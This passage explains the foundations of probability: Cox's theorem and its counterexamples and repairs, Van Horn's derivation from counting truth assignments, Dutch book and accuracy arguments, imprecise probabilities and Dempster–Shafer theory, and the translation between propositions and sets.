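Cox solved this equation on the assumption that S is twice differentiable, and Aczél later did so without that assumption. The solutions are S(x) = (1 − xᵐ)^(1/m), where m can be any positive number. So w(A|C)ᵐ and w(not A|C)ᵐ always add up to 1. The last step is to define p as w raised to the power m. The product rule still holds, because a power of a product is the product of the powers, and we have

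p(A and B|C) = p(A|B and C) × p(B|C),

p(A|C) + p(not A|C) = 1.

Since "A or B" is the denial of "neither A nor B", these two rules imply that p(A or B|C) = p(A|C) + p(B|C) − p(A and B|C). If A and B are incompatible, the last term is 0 and the probabilities add. Conditional probability is basic in this derivation, whereas Kolmogorov defined it as a ratio of unconditional probabilities.

The theorem does not show that the numbers people state must be probabilities. An examiner who gives 0.6 to "genuine" and 0.8 to "not genuine" is incoherent if these are meant as probabilities. But the examiner could satisfy every requirement by using a scale with m = 2, because the squares of the two numbers, 0.36 and 0.64, add up to 1.

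Jaynes held that this derivation made the probability rules "uniquely valid principles of logic in general", with no reference to chance or random variables. He thought any conflicting rules would violate some elementary and nearly inescapable requirement of rationality. The computer scientist Peter Cheeseman called Cox's theorem the "strongest argument" for standard Bayesian probability theory.

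### A gap in the proof

The argument for associativity begins with three propositions and the confidences x, y and z that link them, so it establishes the equation only for values that occur in some such chain of propositions. Solving the equation requires it to hold for every x, y and z in a continuous range, but someone with opinions about finitely many propositions has only finitely many chains.

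Joseph Halpern's *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (2011; journal version 1999) shows that this matters. He states the argument for sets rather than propositions, which makes no difference here. His example has twelve outcomes in four groups of three. Each outcome has a weight, and in general the confidence in an event is its share of the total weight of the outcomes still possible.

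| Group | Weights | First outcome, given first or second | First or second, given the group | First outcome, given the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

(Halpern also multiplies the weights in groups 2 to 4 by large powers of ten, which leaves these fractions unchanged.) The last entry would also be 3/19, but Halpern moves a tiny weight δ from the first outcome to the second whenever all three outcomes of group 4 are still possible.

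In every row, F must map the first two confidences to the third. Groups 2 and 4 give F(3/5, F(5/11, 11/19)) = F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19, while groups 1 and 3 give F(F(3/5, 5/11), 11/19) = F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19, so F is not associative. No rescaling w can turn these confidences into probabilities, because w would have to give (3 − δ)/19 and 3/19 the same value, w(3/5) × w(5/11) × w(11/19).

The example nevertheless meets conditions at least as strong as those in the usual versions of the theorem. There is an infinitely differentiable F that fits all the confidences and is strictly increasing when both inputs are positive, S(x) is 1 − x, and the confidences in incompatible events add. The example can still violate the theorem's conclusion because 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 never occur together in one chain. We can't reject group 4 on the ground that (3 − δ)/19 is not 3/5 of 5/19, because that would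 assume the product rule, which the theorem is supposed to prove.

An older counterexample, by Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, takes the confidence in "A and B" to be the smaller of the two inputs. This rule is associative, but it does not increase strictly with both inputs, so the usual versions of the theorem exclude it. Anyone who thinks a joint claim is exactly as credible as its weaker part therefore has to be persuaded to require a strict increase before the theorem applies.

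Paul Snow pointed out that Cox had explicitly assumed associativity for all values in 1946, so Halpern had refuted only later accounts of Cox. *Cox's Theorem Revisited* (Halpern 1999) accepts this correction, and Snow's mailing-list post *counterexample to cox* (1999) treats the matter as closed. But Halpern thinks the assumption makes the theorem less convincing. Any associative F with continuous second derivatives is already multiplication on some other scale, so assuming associativity supplies most of the conclusion. The proof also needs the equation for S to hold for all values. For justifying the rules, Halpern's point matters more than the history, because a reasoner with finitely many opinions has no obvious reason to care about F's behavior on numbers that never come up.

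### Repairs

Jeff Paris gave a rigorous proof in 1994 by adding a density condition, which requires that for any three numbers between 0 and 1, some chain of propositions has confidences as close to them as we like. The associativity equation then holds for values as close as we like to any x, y and z, and because F is continuous, it must also hold for x, y and z themselves. But the condition requires infinitely many propositions, so the theorem no longer applies to a pair of dice, whose 36 equally likely outcomes leave no confidence between 35/36 and 1. Paris wrote that once one fills in the details, "some of the attractiveness of the original is lost".

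Halpern describes two ways to keep finite problems. The first is to add an endless supply of coin tosses to the problem, so the reasoner must have opinions about coins as well as documents. The second is to require the same F and S for all problems, so that the dice, the document and everything else together supply the necessary chains. Halpern finds the second more reasonable and thinks it fits what Cox and Jaynes had in mind. Both approaches exclude confidence that comes in a fixed number of grades, such as "impossible", "unlikely", "even", "likely" and "certain".

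Stefan Arnborg and Gunnar Sjödin instead assume refinability, which means roughly that a case can always be split into finer ones. According to Terenin and Draper, this assumption resembles density but is more natural in some settings.

Terenin and Draper replace density with a requirement about repetition. If the rules work for one situation, they must also work for two separate copies of it, where the confidence in "A in the first copy and B in the second" is F of the two separate confidences. This requirement excludes Halpern's example. With three copies of his twelve outcomes, we can choose a proposition with confidence 3/5 from the first, one with 5/11 from the second and one with 11/19 from the third. The three values then belong to a single chain, so the two ways of combining them must agree.

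Repeated rolls also provide the missing values for dice. A double six has probability 1/36, two in a row 1/1,296 and three in a row 1/46,656. As the run gets longer, its probability approaches 0 and the probability of its negation approaches 1. Together with a continuity axiom, these values are meant to extend the associativity equation to the whole range. Terenin and Draper then cite Aczél for the product rule and Paris for the last step in deriving the sum rule.

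Terenin and Draper present the repetition axiom as part of consistency with logic, because we can always describe what it would be for the same thing to happen again. But the axiom also assumes that what happens in one copy has no effect on confidence about the other. Real repetitions often don't meet this condition. If you don't know whether a coin is biased, a first head should make you more confident of a second. The axiom is therefore about imaginary, unconnected copies, and a critic may doubt that these should constrain an examiner's opinion of one letter. Terenin and Draper find it interesting that repeated events, which are central to the frequency interpretation, can have this role in an argument about confidence.

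Terenin and Draper's continuity axiom requires that, for any sequence of propositions in which each implies the next, confidence in them rises to the confidence in the limit of the sequence. Together with finite additivity, this yields countable additivity. The probabilities of the first n events in a list of mutually exclusive events sum to the probability of their union, and as n grows these sums approach the probability of the union of the whole list. Jaynes's version of the theorem yields only finite additivity. However, for finitely additive probabilities the axiom is equivalent to countable additivity, as Kolmogorov's continuity condition was, so it gives someone who rejects countable additivity, as de Finetti did, little reason to change his mind. Terenin and Draper acknowledge that the axiom has long been controversial.

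### Numbers and two-valued logic

These repairs do not change the first requirement, that every confidence is a real number. It implies that, for any two propositions, a reasoner must be more confident in one or equally confident in both. Halpern calls this a strong assumption. For example, an examiner may be unable to say whether a letter is more likely to be genuine than a stranger is to be left-handed. Some rival theories use intervals instead of single numbers.

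The philosopher Mark Colyvan objects that the theorem also presupposes classical logic, in particular the law of the excluded middle, which states that either a proposition or its negation is true. The derivation of the sum rule depends on classical logic because it treats "A or not A" as certain and "not not A" as equivalent to A. In some logics, one or both of these assumptions do not hold.

The objection limits the theorem's scope but doesn't undermine it where classical logic applies. A letter either is or isn't in Darwin's handwriting, so an examiner can use the sum rule for that question. "The letter is in good condition" may have borderline cases that are neither clearly true nor clearly false, and the theorem provides no argument for using the sum rule in those cases. Jaynes had excluded such propositions from the start, though he hoped to relax the restriction later.

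### Counting truth assignments

In *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, Van Horn (2017) keeps classical logic but drops most of Cox's other premises. He does not assume that confidence is a number, that any two degrees of confidence can be compared, or that the confidence in "A and B" depends on particular other confidences.

In propositional logic, a premise X either proves A, disproves A or leaves it open. Van Horn looks for a function that grades the open cases. The same function must serve for every subject, and its only inputs are X and A, so X has to contain everything relevant that the reasoner knows. (He replies to Halpern on the same grounds, since the twelve-outcome example assumes that each problem may have its own function.) He then sets four requirements:

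1. Replacing X or A with a logically equivalent statement leaves the confidence unchanged.
2. So does introducing a new symbol as an abbreviation for some statement.
3. So does adding a consistent premise that shares no symbols with X or A.
4. If X proves that A implies B, but not that B implies A, then A receives strictly less confidence than B.

A truth assignment marks each basic statement as true or false. Van Horn proves that his requirements leave only one possibility, apart from a change of scale:

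P(A|X) = (number of truth assignments that satisfy both A and X) / (number that satisfy X).

For a die, let X be the proposition that exactly one of the six faces comes up and that the face is odd. Three truth assignments satisfy X, and one of them also satisfies "1 or 2", so the probability of "1 or 2" given X is 1/3.

Suppose n assignments satisfy X and m of these also satisfy A. The second requirement lets us introduce a new symbol for each of the n assignments, restate the problem in these symbols, and discard the old ones. Every problem then reduces to whether one of the first m of n exclusive alternatives is true, so the confidence can depend only on m and n. Adding an irrelevant premise that exactly one of k unrelated statements is true multiplies both m and n by k. By the third requirement, this does not change the confidence, so only the ratio m/n matters. By the fourth requirement,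 a larger ratio always means more confidence. The product and sum rules then follow from counting assignments.

Van Horn's argument starts from propositions but leads back to a set of cases. The truth assignments that satisfy X are mutually exclusive and exactly one is correct, so they form an outcome space. The proposition A corresponds to a subset of that space, and its probability is the relative size of the subset. (Stone's theorem generalizes this link between propositions and sets.) Van Horn in effect derives Laplace's classical definition as a theorem, with a precise account of what counts as a case.

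Van Horn gets unequal probabilities from equally weighted cases by letting the premise describe hidden details. For example, a loaded die has probability 1/2 for a six and 1/10 for each other face if the premise X describes ten hidden states, five that produce a six and one for each of the other five faces.

Hidden details also answer Carnap's objection to counting all assignments equally. If no premise connects one toss of a coin to the next, a hundred heads in a row leave the probability of another head at 1/2, and nobody could learn from experience. Suppose instead that X is the premise that the coin is ordinary, two-headed or two-tailed, and that each toss shows one of its two faces. With three kinds of coin and four ways for the faces to land in two tosses, there are 3 × 4 = 12 assignments. Six have heads on the first toss, and five of those also have heads on the second, so the first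 head raises the probability of a second from 1/2 to 5/6.

Subdividing cases changes probabilities here too, as it does under the classical definition. If we add the statement "the dealer forged it" and the premise that, if he did, the letter is not genuine, there are three assignments instead of two, and the probability of "genuine" again falls from 1/2 to 1/3. An examiner who can name eight incompatible methods of forgery, and allows that there may be others, gets 1/10. The four requirements permit these changes because the added premises are neither definitions nor irrelevant.

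Van Horn would reply that the first count left out information that divides the cases unevenly. This reply works well for Bertrand's boxes, where listing the contents of every drawer in all three boxes corrects the mistaken answer of 1/2. But the contents of the boxes are part of the problem, whereas an examiner who learns the names of eight methods of forgery learns nothing about whether anyone used them. To get a sensible probability, the examiner must also include in X some information about how common each method is, which logic does not supply.

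Cox's theorem establishes less, because it does not determine the starting numbers. Someone who accepts its premises, including one of the repairs, must combine confidences by the product and sum rules on some scale. An examiner who begins with 1/2 for "genuine" can follow these rules, and so can one who begins with 0.8. Jaynes thought that principles for assigning probabilities from incomplete information, which the theorem does not provide, made up fully half of the theory that people need in practice.

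## Arguments from sure loss and from accuracy

Cox's theorem lets reasoners choose the scale on which they measure confidence. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti fixed the scale by measuring confidence in a proposition as the price a person considers fair for a bet on it. If a person's prices break the probability rules, there is a set of bets that the person considers individually fair but that together lose money whatever happens. A later argument uses nearly the same mathematics, with lost accuracy in place of lost money.

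### Confidence as a price

Ramsey took the strength of a belief to be, roughly, how far a person is prepared to act on it. De Finetti used bets to make this exact. He proposed that your confidence in rain tomorrow is the price at which you would be willing to either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 euro if it rains and nothing otherwise. If that price is 0.60 euros, your confidence is 0.6.

You have to name the price before you know whether you will be buying or selling, which discourages you from misstating it. If you named 0.70, someone could sell you the ticket for more than you think it is worth, and if you named 0.50, someone could buy it from you for less.

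De Finetti offered this as a definition of confidence. As Titelbaum explains in *Precise Credences*, the definition had problems accounting for people whose betting varies from one occasion to the next, and philosophers now tend to treat betting as only one effect of confidence. The argument from sure loss needs only the weaker claim that someone with confidence 0.6 in rain should consider 0.60 a fair price for the ticket.

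### When prices guarantee a loss

Suppose you would pay 0.60 for the ticket on rain and 0.50 for a similar ticket on no rain. Together they cost you 1.10, and exactly one of them pays 1, so you lose 0.10 whatever the weather. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by your own prices but together lose money in every case. If your prices were 0.60 and 0.30, an opponent would buy both tickets from you for 0.90, and you would have to pay out 1.

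Ramsey mentioned the danger of a sure loss only in passing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. De Finetti's theorem extends the point to any finite set of propositions. If their prices are incoherent, meaning that no probability measure could have produced them, then some combination of bets at those prices loses in every case, which is called a Dutch book. If the prices are coherent, no finite combination of bets does. John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman independently proved this second half in 1955. The argument needs both halves, because a risk that coherent people shared would be no reason to become coherent.

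*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) presents a geometrical proof, due to de Finetti, that covers both directions:

1. Write the prices for n propositions as a point c = (c₁, …, cₙ). Write each possible world as a point w, with 1 for every true proposition and 0 for every false one. For "rain" and "no rain", c is (0.6, 0.5) and the worlds are (1, 0) and (0, 1).
2. The prices are coherent exactly when c is a weighted average of the worlds, where the weights are the worlds' probabilities. Let K be the set of all such averages. Here K is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1).
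3. Let S = (S₁, …, Sₙ) be the stakes, with a negative stake for a bet that you sell. You pay S · c and receive S · w, where the dot means that we multiply matching entries and add the results. Your gain is S · (w − c).
4. If c lies outside K, let c* be the point of K nearest to c, and choose the stakes S = c − c*. The hyperplane through c* at right angles to S (a line, in this example) separates c from K. No world can lie on c's side of it, since a small step from c* towards that world would then stay in K and come closer to c. So S · (w − c*) ≤ 0, and your gain is at most −S · S, which is negative in every world.
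5. If c lies in K, average your gain over the worlds, using the weights that produce c. The average is S · (c − c) = 0, so the gain cannot be negative in every world.

In the example, c* is (0.55, 0.45) and the stakes S are (0.05, 0.05). Multiplying both stakes by 20 gives the earlier purchase of one ticket of each kind, with its loss of 0.10.

A computer can run the same test by linear programming. It looks for non-negative weights on the worlds that add up to 1 and reproduce the prices. If no such weights exist, then by the duality theorem of linear programming, some choice of stakes loses in every world.

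Coherent prices rule out a sure loss, but they can still allow bets that might lose money and can never make any. For example, someone who is certain of rain would pay 1 for a ticket that pays at most 1. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* states that coherent prices exclude these bets too, but this is true only if every world has a positive probability.

Allowing only finitely many bets also affects which opinions count as coherent. Suppose someone gives probability 0 to each whole number in a random draw but is certain that some number will come up. They would sell a ticket on every number for nothing, each paying 1 euro if its number is drawn, and would be certain to lose 1 euro. De Finetti, who rejected countable additivity, considered only finite sets of bets, so these opinions are coherent by his standard.

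### Why should possible losses matter?

A person with incoherent prices can refuse to bet, or may never meet anyone who can find a combination of bets that guarantees a loss. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter answered this objection by imagining people who must post prices and let an opponent choose the bets. But someone forced to do this may have good reason to announce prices that differ from their real opinions.

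David Christensen has a better answer in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*. Someone who believes P but disbelieves "P or Q" falls short of ideal rationality, even if this never harms them. Being more confident of P than of "P or Q" seems to be much the same kind of failure. On this view, the bets only reveal a conflict already present in the opinions. If 0.60 and 0.50 are fair prices for the two weather tickets, then 1.10 is a fair price for the pair, but the pair is obviously worth 1.

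That diagnosis still assumes that we can add the prices, which philosophers call the package principle. You might pay 0.60 for a ticket on rain or 0.50 for a ticket on no rain, but not 1.10 for both. A critic can fairly object that adding prices assumes much of the rule that probabilities add, an objection similar to Halpern's complaint about assuming associativity in Cox's theorem. The usual defence is that, if you care only about money and value every euro equally, owning one ticket does not change what another is worth to you.

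However, few people value every euro equally. Suppose someone has 100 euros and values money by its logarithm, so that every doubling of wealth is worth the same. This person would pay at most about 38.20 euros for a ticket that pays 100 euros if a fair coin lands heads, despite having confidence 1/2 in heads. For a ticket that pays 1 euro, they would pay up to about 0.499 euros, so when stakes are small, the price as a fraction of the payout nearly matches their confidence.

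Ramsey removed money from the argument by measuring value itself. He used a proposition that the person considers as likely to be true as false, and whose truth does not matter to them. Suppose the person finds one result exactly as attractive as a gamble that gives one of two other results if the proposition is true and the other if it is false. The first result then lies halfway between the other two in value. This method assumes that the person's preferences are orderly enough to fit such a scale.

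The philosopher Alan Hájek noticed that the argument also seems to work in reverse. If you are willing to sell tickets at 0.60 and 0.50, someone might buy both, and you would be certain to gain 0.10. Hájek called this a Czech book. His solution is to suppose that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Someone with the coherent prices 0.55 and 0.45 would then also sell at 0.60 and 0.50 and make the same certain gain. Coherent people can therefore take the certain gains without being open to the certain losses.

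### From money to accuracy

Even if those replies succeed, they may show only that incoherence is imprudent. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) looked for a reason to be coherent that concerns truth instead. A full belief gets no credit for being nearly right, but degrees of confidence are more accurate the higher they are for truths and the lower they are for falsehoods. Joyce held that rational people must aim for opinions that, in their best judgement, are likely to be at least as accurate as any alternative.

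The Brier score, one measure of inaccuracy, is the squared difference between a stated probability and 1 if the proposition is true, or 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. The table gives total scores for three pairs of opinions about rain and no rain.

| Confidence in rain, in no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |
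| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The coherent pair (0.55, 0.45) has a better Brier score than (0.6, 0.5) in both cases, so you can tell that it is more accurate without knowing which case holds. It is also the point c* from the betting proof. The total Brier score is the squared distance from the opinions to the actual world, and moving to the nearest point of K brings the opinions closer to every world. The improvement is 0.005 in each case, which is the squared distance between the two pairs.

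The table also shows that a coherent replacement can be less accurate than the original pair. Keeping 0.6 for rain and reducing the other number to 0.4, perhaps the most natural repair, gives a less accurate pair if it stays dry. Under the Brier score, only coherent pairs with a confidence in rain between about 0.547 and 0.552 are certain to be more accurate than the original.

De Finetti and Savage had already applied this mathematics to monetary penalties. In their game, a miser receives a dollar for stating some probabilities and pays back a penalty based on the Brier score. A miser who states 0.6 for a proposition and 0.2 for its negation pays 10 cents if the proposition is true and 50 cents if it is false. Stating 0.7 and 0.3 would have saved a cent either way. Joyce used the scores without the payments, so the argument no longer depends on bets or on anyone's attitude to money.

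In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007), Predd, Osherson and colleagues extended the result to a large class of scores. A score is strictly proper if anyone whose confidence is p expects a lower penalty from stating p than from stating anything else. The Brier score is strictly proper: if your confidence is 0.6, you expect a penalty of 0.24 from stating 0.6 and 0.2425 from stating 0.65. Suppose any continuous, strictly proper score is totalled over finitely many propositions. Then for every incoherent set of opinions, some coherent set has a lower penalty in every world, and no other set does at least as well as a coherent set in every world.

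The theorem covers every kind of incoherence. For example, suppose a forecaster gives 0.95 to one event and 0.55 to another that must occur if the first does. Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.9 would have a lower Brier score in all three possible cases.

Others have since relaxed the assumptions. Michael Nielsen and Alexander Pruss separately proved the result for continuous scores that are not sums over propositions, after Richard Pettigrew's attempted proof turned out to contain errors. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating countably many forecasts*, handle infinitely many forecasts by comparing finitely many scores at a time.

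Continuity is harder to give up. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, Pruss (2021) found the weakest condition that can replace it and constructed a strictly proper score that violates that condition. The score applies to forecasts about two possibilities, with higher scores being better, and it jumps where the forecast makes the two equally probable. Every coherent forecast scores less than 0.71 in at least one of the two cases. The score can therefore give some incoherent forecast 1.2 in both cases without any coherent forecast beating it in both, even though every coherent forecaster expects their own forecast to score more than 1.2. Requiring a measure of accuracy to have no such jumps is reasonable, but it is a further assumption about accuracy that does not follow from the probability rules.

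### The choice of scoring rule

If we measured inaccuracy by the plain distance from the truth instead of squaring the differences, no pair of numbers could beat another both when it rains and when it stays dry, because each pair's penalties in the two cases would add up to 2. For example, (0.6, 0.5) and (0.55, 0.45) would both get a penalty of 0.9 if it rains and 1.1 if it stays dry.

When exactly one of three possibilities must be true, plain distance even favours incoherence. Someone who gives each possibility 1/3 always gets a penalty of 4/3, while someone who gives 0 to all three always gets a penalty of 1. The accuracy argument therefore fails unless there is some reason to reject this measure.

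Defenders of the accuracy argument reject the absolute-difference penalty because it is not proper, meaning that you can expect a lower penalty from stating a confidence other than your own. If your confidence is 0.6, you expect a penalty of 0.48 from stating 0.6, 0.47 from stating 0.65 and only 0.40 from stating 1. To minimize your expected penalty, you should therefore become certain without new evidence. That is absurd if you are 0.6 confident of drawing a red ball from an urn because you know that 60 of its 100 balls are red.

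This is a good reason to avoid plain distance, but the argument is still not neutral. Strict propriety guarantees that coherent people never expect to do better by changing their numbers. It gives no such guarantee for incoherent people, so someone who doubts that opinions should be coherent can ask why coherent ones should be favoured in this way. Joyce criticised an earlier argument by Roger Rosenkrantz, based on the Brier score, for begging the question, and tried instead to derive the result from general constraints on accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* presents Joyce's constraints alongside those of later authors, and strict propriety is now the most common assumption.

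The result for rain holds under the logarithmic score as well as the Brier score. The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever turns out true. The total for (0.55, 0.45) is 1.196 if it rains and 1.597 if it stays dry, compared with 1.204 and 1.609 for (0.6, 0.5).

Coherent opinions can still be absurd. Somebody in a desert who gives 0.99 to rain tomorrow and 0.01 to no rain is safe from Dutch books, and no other pair is certain to be more accurate. If it stays dry, this person's Brier score is 1.96, while the incoherent pair (0.6, 0.5) scores 0.61. The usual reply is that coherence is only a minimum requirement, and that one can add others, such as matching confidence to any known chances. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* adapts its proof to that requirement by replacing the possible worlds with the possible chances.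 Someone who pays 0.50 euros for a ticket that returns one euro if a die they know to be fair lands on six will not necessarily lose, but they pay three times what the ticket is worth on average. This requirement does not help when nobody knows the chances.

### When one number claims too much

Both arguments assume that people have an exact degree of confidence in each proposition. Suppose you have tested one coin thoroughly and know that it is fair, but you know nothing about the bias of a second coin. If you must give a single number for heads on the next toss, 1/2 seems right for both, but your evidence about them is very different. You might be willing to trade tickets on the tested coin at 0.50 but prefer not to trade on the other at all.

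Defenders of exact numbers reply that the difference appears in your conditional probabilities. If you consider every bias of the unknown coin equally likely, ten heads in a row should raise your probability of another head from 1/2 to 11/12. For the coin you know to be fair, your probability should stay at 1/2. But considering every bias equally likely is itself a very exact opinion, and someone who knows nothing about the coin may not hold it.

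An alternative is to represent opinions by a set of probability measures. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains, each measure is one way of making a vague opinion exact. The lowest and highest values that the measures assign to a proposition are its lower and upper probabilities. If you know only that the second coin's chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.7, your lower probability for heads is 0.3 and your upper probability is 0.7.

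In 1961, the statistician Cedric Smith interpreted lower and upper probabilities in terms of bets. *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (Vicig and Seidenfeld, 2011) describes his interpretation. You would buy a ticket for anything less than the lower probability and sell it for anything more than the upper one. At prices between the two, you may decline to trade. De Finetti's method is the special case in which the two prices are equal.

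Dempster–Shafer theory, named after Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, produces similar intervals in a different way. It divides a total weight of 1 among sets of outcomes, and the weight on a set need not be divided among its members. The lower end of an event's interval is its belief, the total weight on sets that lie wholly inside the event. The upper end is its plausibility, the total weight on sets that overlap the event. For the fair coin, {heads} and {tails} each get 1/2. For a coin about which you know nothing, {heads, tails} gets all the weight.

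| | Coin you know to be fair | Coin of unknown bias |
|---|---|---|
| Single probability of heads | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Set of probabilities of heads | only 1/2 | every number from 0 to 1 |
| Belief in heads | 1/2 | 0 |
| Plausibility of heads | 1/2 | 1 |

For the unknown coin, heads and tails each get belief 0, but "heads or tails" gets belief 1, so belief functions break the addition rule. They also violate Cox's assumption that confidence in a proposition determines confidence in its negation. Heads and an impossible event both get belief 0, but their negations get belief 0 and 1, respectively.

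The theory is useful for evidence that supports one side without supporting the other. Suppose a witness whom you consider 90% reliable reports that a coin landed heads. You can put 0.9 on {heads} and 0.1 on {heads, tails}, because an unreliable report is no evidence of tails. If a second, independent and equally reliable witness agrees, Dempster's rule for combining evidence multiplies the two weights of 0.1, which leaves 0.01 on {heads, tails} and raises belief in heads to 0.99.

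De Finetti was sceptical of intervals, partly because they tend to produce vague conclusions. Suppose the probability that a doctor visits a patient is between 0.80 and 0.95, and the probability of a cure, given a visit, is between 0.25 and 0.40. The probability of a visit and a cure is then between 0.20 and 0.38. De Finetti and Savage argued in 1962 that an interval describes incomplete knowledge of an exact opinion. Similarly, if you know only the longest and shortest sides of a triangle, you can give limits for its area, but the triangle has a definite area. The comparison suits someone who has not thought hard about a price, but it is less convincing for the unknown coin, where there may be no exact opinion to discover.

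De Finetti and Savage also gave an example in which intervals seem to cost money. A seller offers 100 tickets that each pay 100 euros if an event A occurs, priced at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 euros. Another 100 tickets, at the same prices, each pay 100 euros if A does not occur. Someone with probability 0.63 for A buys the 63 cheapest tickets on A and the 37 cheapest against it, and ends up 3,581 euros ahead if A occurs and 981 ahead if it does not. Someone with the interval from 0.53 to 0.73 buys only 53 and 27, and ends up with 90 euros less than the first buyer in both cases. The twenty tickets left unbought would have cost 910 euros and returned 1,000 whether or not A occurred.

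Vicig and Seidenfeld reject the assumption that this buyer would judge the tickets one at a time. The twenty extra tickets together produce a gain of 90 euros under every measure in the interval, so a buyer who compares whole purchases would not pass them up. Comparing whole purchases means giving up the package principle, because a pair of tickets can be worth more than the sum of the prices you would pay for each alone. It can also leave the buyer with no reason to choose one purchase over another. The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule permits any option that is best by at least one measure in the set, which here allows many purchases, from 53 tickets on A and 47 against it to 73 and 27.

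Comparing whole purchases does not help if the offers arrive one at a time and you do not know what is coming. Suppose someone offers you, for 0.01 euros, a ticket that pays one euro if a coin of unknown bias lands heads. Your lower probability for heads is 0, so you may refuse. Later you get the same offer for tails, and you may refuse that too, although the two tickets together would have cost 0.02 euros and paid one euro whichever way the coin landed. No exact probability of heads would justify refusing both.

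## Exchanging sets for propositions, and where the exchange fails

Halpern stated Cox's argument for sets instead of propositions without changing its substance, and in de Finetti's betting theorem, a possible world is a list of true and false propositions. Both rely on an exact translation between propositions and sets, which works for any reasoning that applies only "and", "or" and "not" to finitely many sentences. The translation alone is not enough for infinite lists, conditions of probability zero, or the words "all" and "some".

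### Two sentences and four worlds

Take the sentences "it rained" and "the street is wet". Each can be true or false, so there are four possible worlds. Suppose someone is 0.3 confident that it rained, 0.9 confident that the street is wet if it rained, and 0.1 confident that it is wet if it did not. The product rule gives each world a probability:

| World | It rained | The street is wet | Probability |
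|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | true | true | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
| w₂ | true | false | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 |
| w₃ | false | true | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 |
| w₄ | false | false | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 |

Every sentence built from these two corresponds to the set of worlds in which it is true. "It rained" becomes {w₁, w₂} and "the street is wet" becomes {w₁, w₃}. Joining them with "and" gives the intersection, {w₁}, and joining them with "or" gives the union, {w₁, w₂, w₃}. "It did not rain" is the complement of "it rained", {w₃, w₄}. You can find a sentence's probability either by adding up the probabilities of its worlds or by applying the rules for propositions to the three original numbers.

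| | Adding up worlds | Using the rules for propositions |
|---|---|---|
| The street is wet | 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34 | 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34 |
| It rained or the street is wet | 0.27 + 0.03 + 0.07 = 0.37 | 0.3 + 0.34 − 0.27 = 0.37 |
| It rained, given that the street is wet | 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 0.79 | 0.9 × 0.3 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79 |

Four worlds have only 16 subsets, but the two sentences generate infinitely many others, such as "it is not true that it did not rain". Weisberg, in *Varieties of Bayesianism*, considers sets tidier for this reason. Each possibility is a single set, whereas with sentences one must first prove that equivalent sentences have the same probability.

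Weisberg also has an example that seems to favour sentences over sets. Lois Lane does not know that Superman is Clark Kent. "Superman will save the world today" and "Clark Kent will save the world today" describe the same outcome, so they correspond to the same set and must have the same probability. Yet Lois could reasonably give the first 0.9 and the second 0.01, which she can do if they count as separate basic sentences. The translation still works if the worlds are the ones Lois considers possible, including some in which Superman saves the world and Kent does not. Once she is certain that the two sentences have the same truth value, those worlds have probability 0 and her two probabilities must be equal.

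Stone's representation theorem extends the translation to any collection of propositions, however large, that obeys classical logic and contains the "and", "or" and "not" of its members. We can pair each proposition with a subset of a single set of points so that "and", "or" and "not" become intersection, union and complement, and propositions that are not equivalent get different subsets. Each point is in effect a possible world, a consistent choice of "true" or "false" for every proposition in the collection.

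The Loomis–Sikorski theorem covers collections in which every infinite list of propositions also has an "or". These collections correspond to sets too, with infinite unions, but only if we ignore differences between sets that are negligible in a precise sense. Terenin and Draper use the two theorems to explain why a theory about propositions can use Kolmogorov's collections of events. So when we reason with finitely many propositions, our calculations are the same whether we use sets or propositions.

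### A lottery over all the whole numbers

A sentence of propositional logic has finite length, so "Ticket 1 wins, or ticket 2 wins, or ticket 3 wins", continued without end, is not one. The finite rules therefore do not determine its probability from the probabilities of its parts. In Kolmogorov's theory, countable additivity determines that probability.

De Finetti rejected countable additivity mainly because it rules out a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number, and he thought such a lottery was possible. There are functions that give every ticket probability 0 and still obey the finite rules, but the proof Weisberg cites uses a principle of set theory to show that they exist without constructing one.

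Accepting the lottery has odd consequences. Suppose there are two independent lotteries of this kind, and you learn that ticket 5,000 won the first. Only finitely many tickets are numbered 5,000 or lower, so you become certain that the winning number in the second is higher. The same would happen whatever number won the first. But if you looked at the second result first, you would become certain that the first number was higher. Before looking at either, you already know that which number you will think is higher depends only on which result you look at first.

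Rejecting the lottery also has a drawback. Under countable additivity, some finite set of tickets must have at least 99% of the probability, and another at least 99.9%, so someone who knows nothing about the draw must still favour some tickets heavily over others.

Defenders of countable additivity point to theorems about learning. In *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, Gaifman and Snir (1982) proved that as the results of sufficiently detailed tests accumulate, the probability of a hypothesis approaches 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, except in a set of worlds with probability 0. The proof needs countable additivity.

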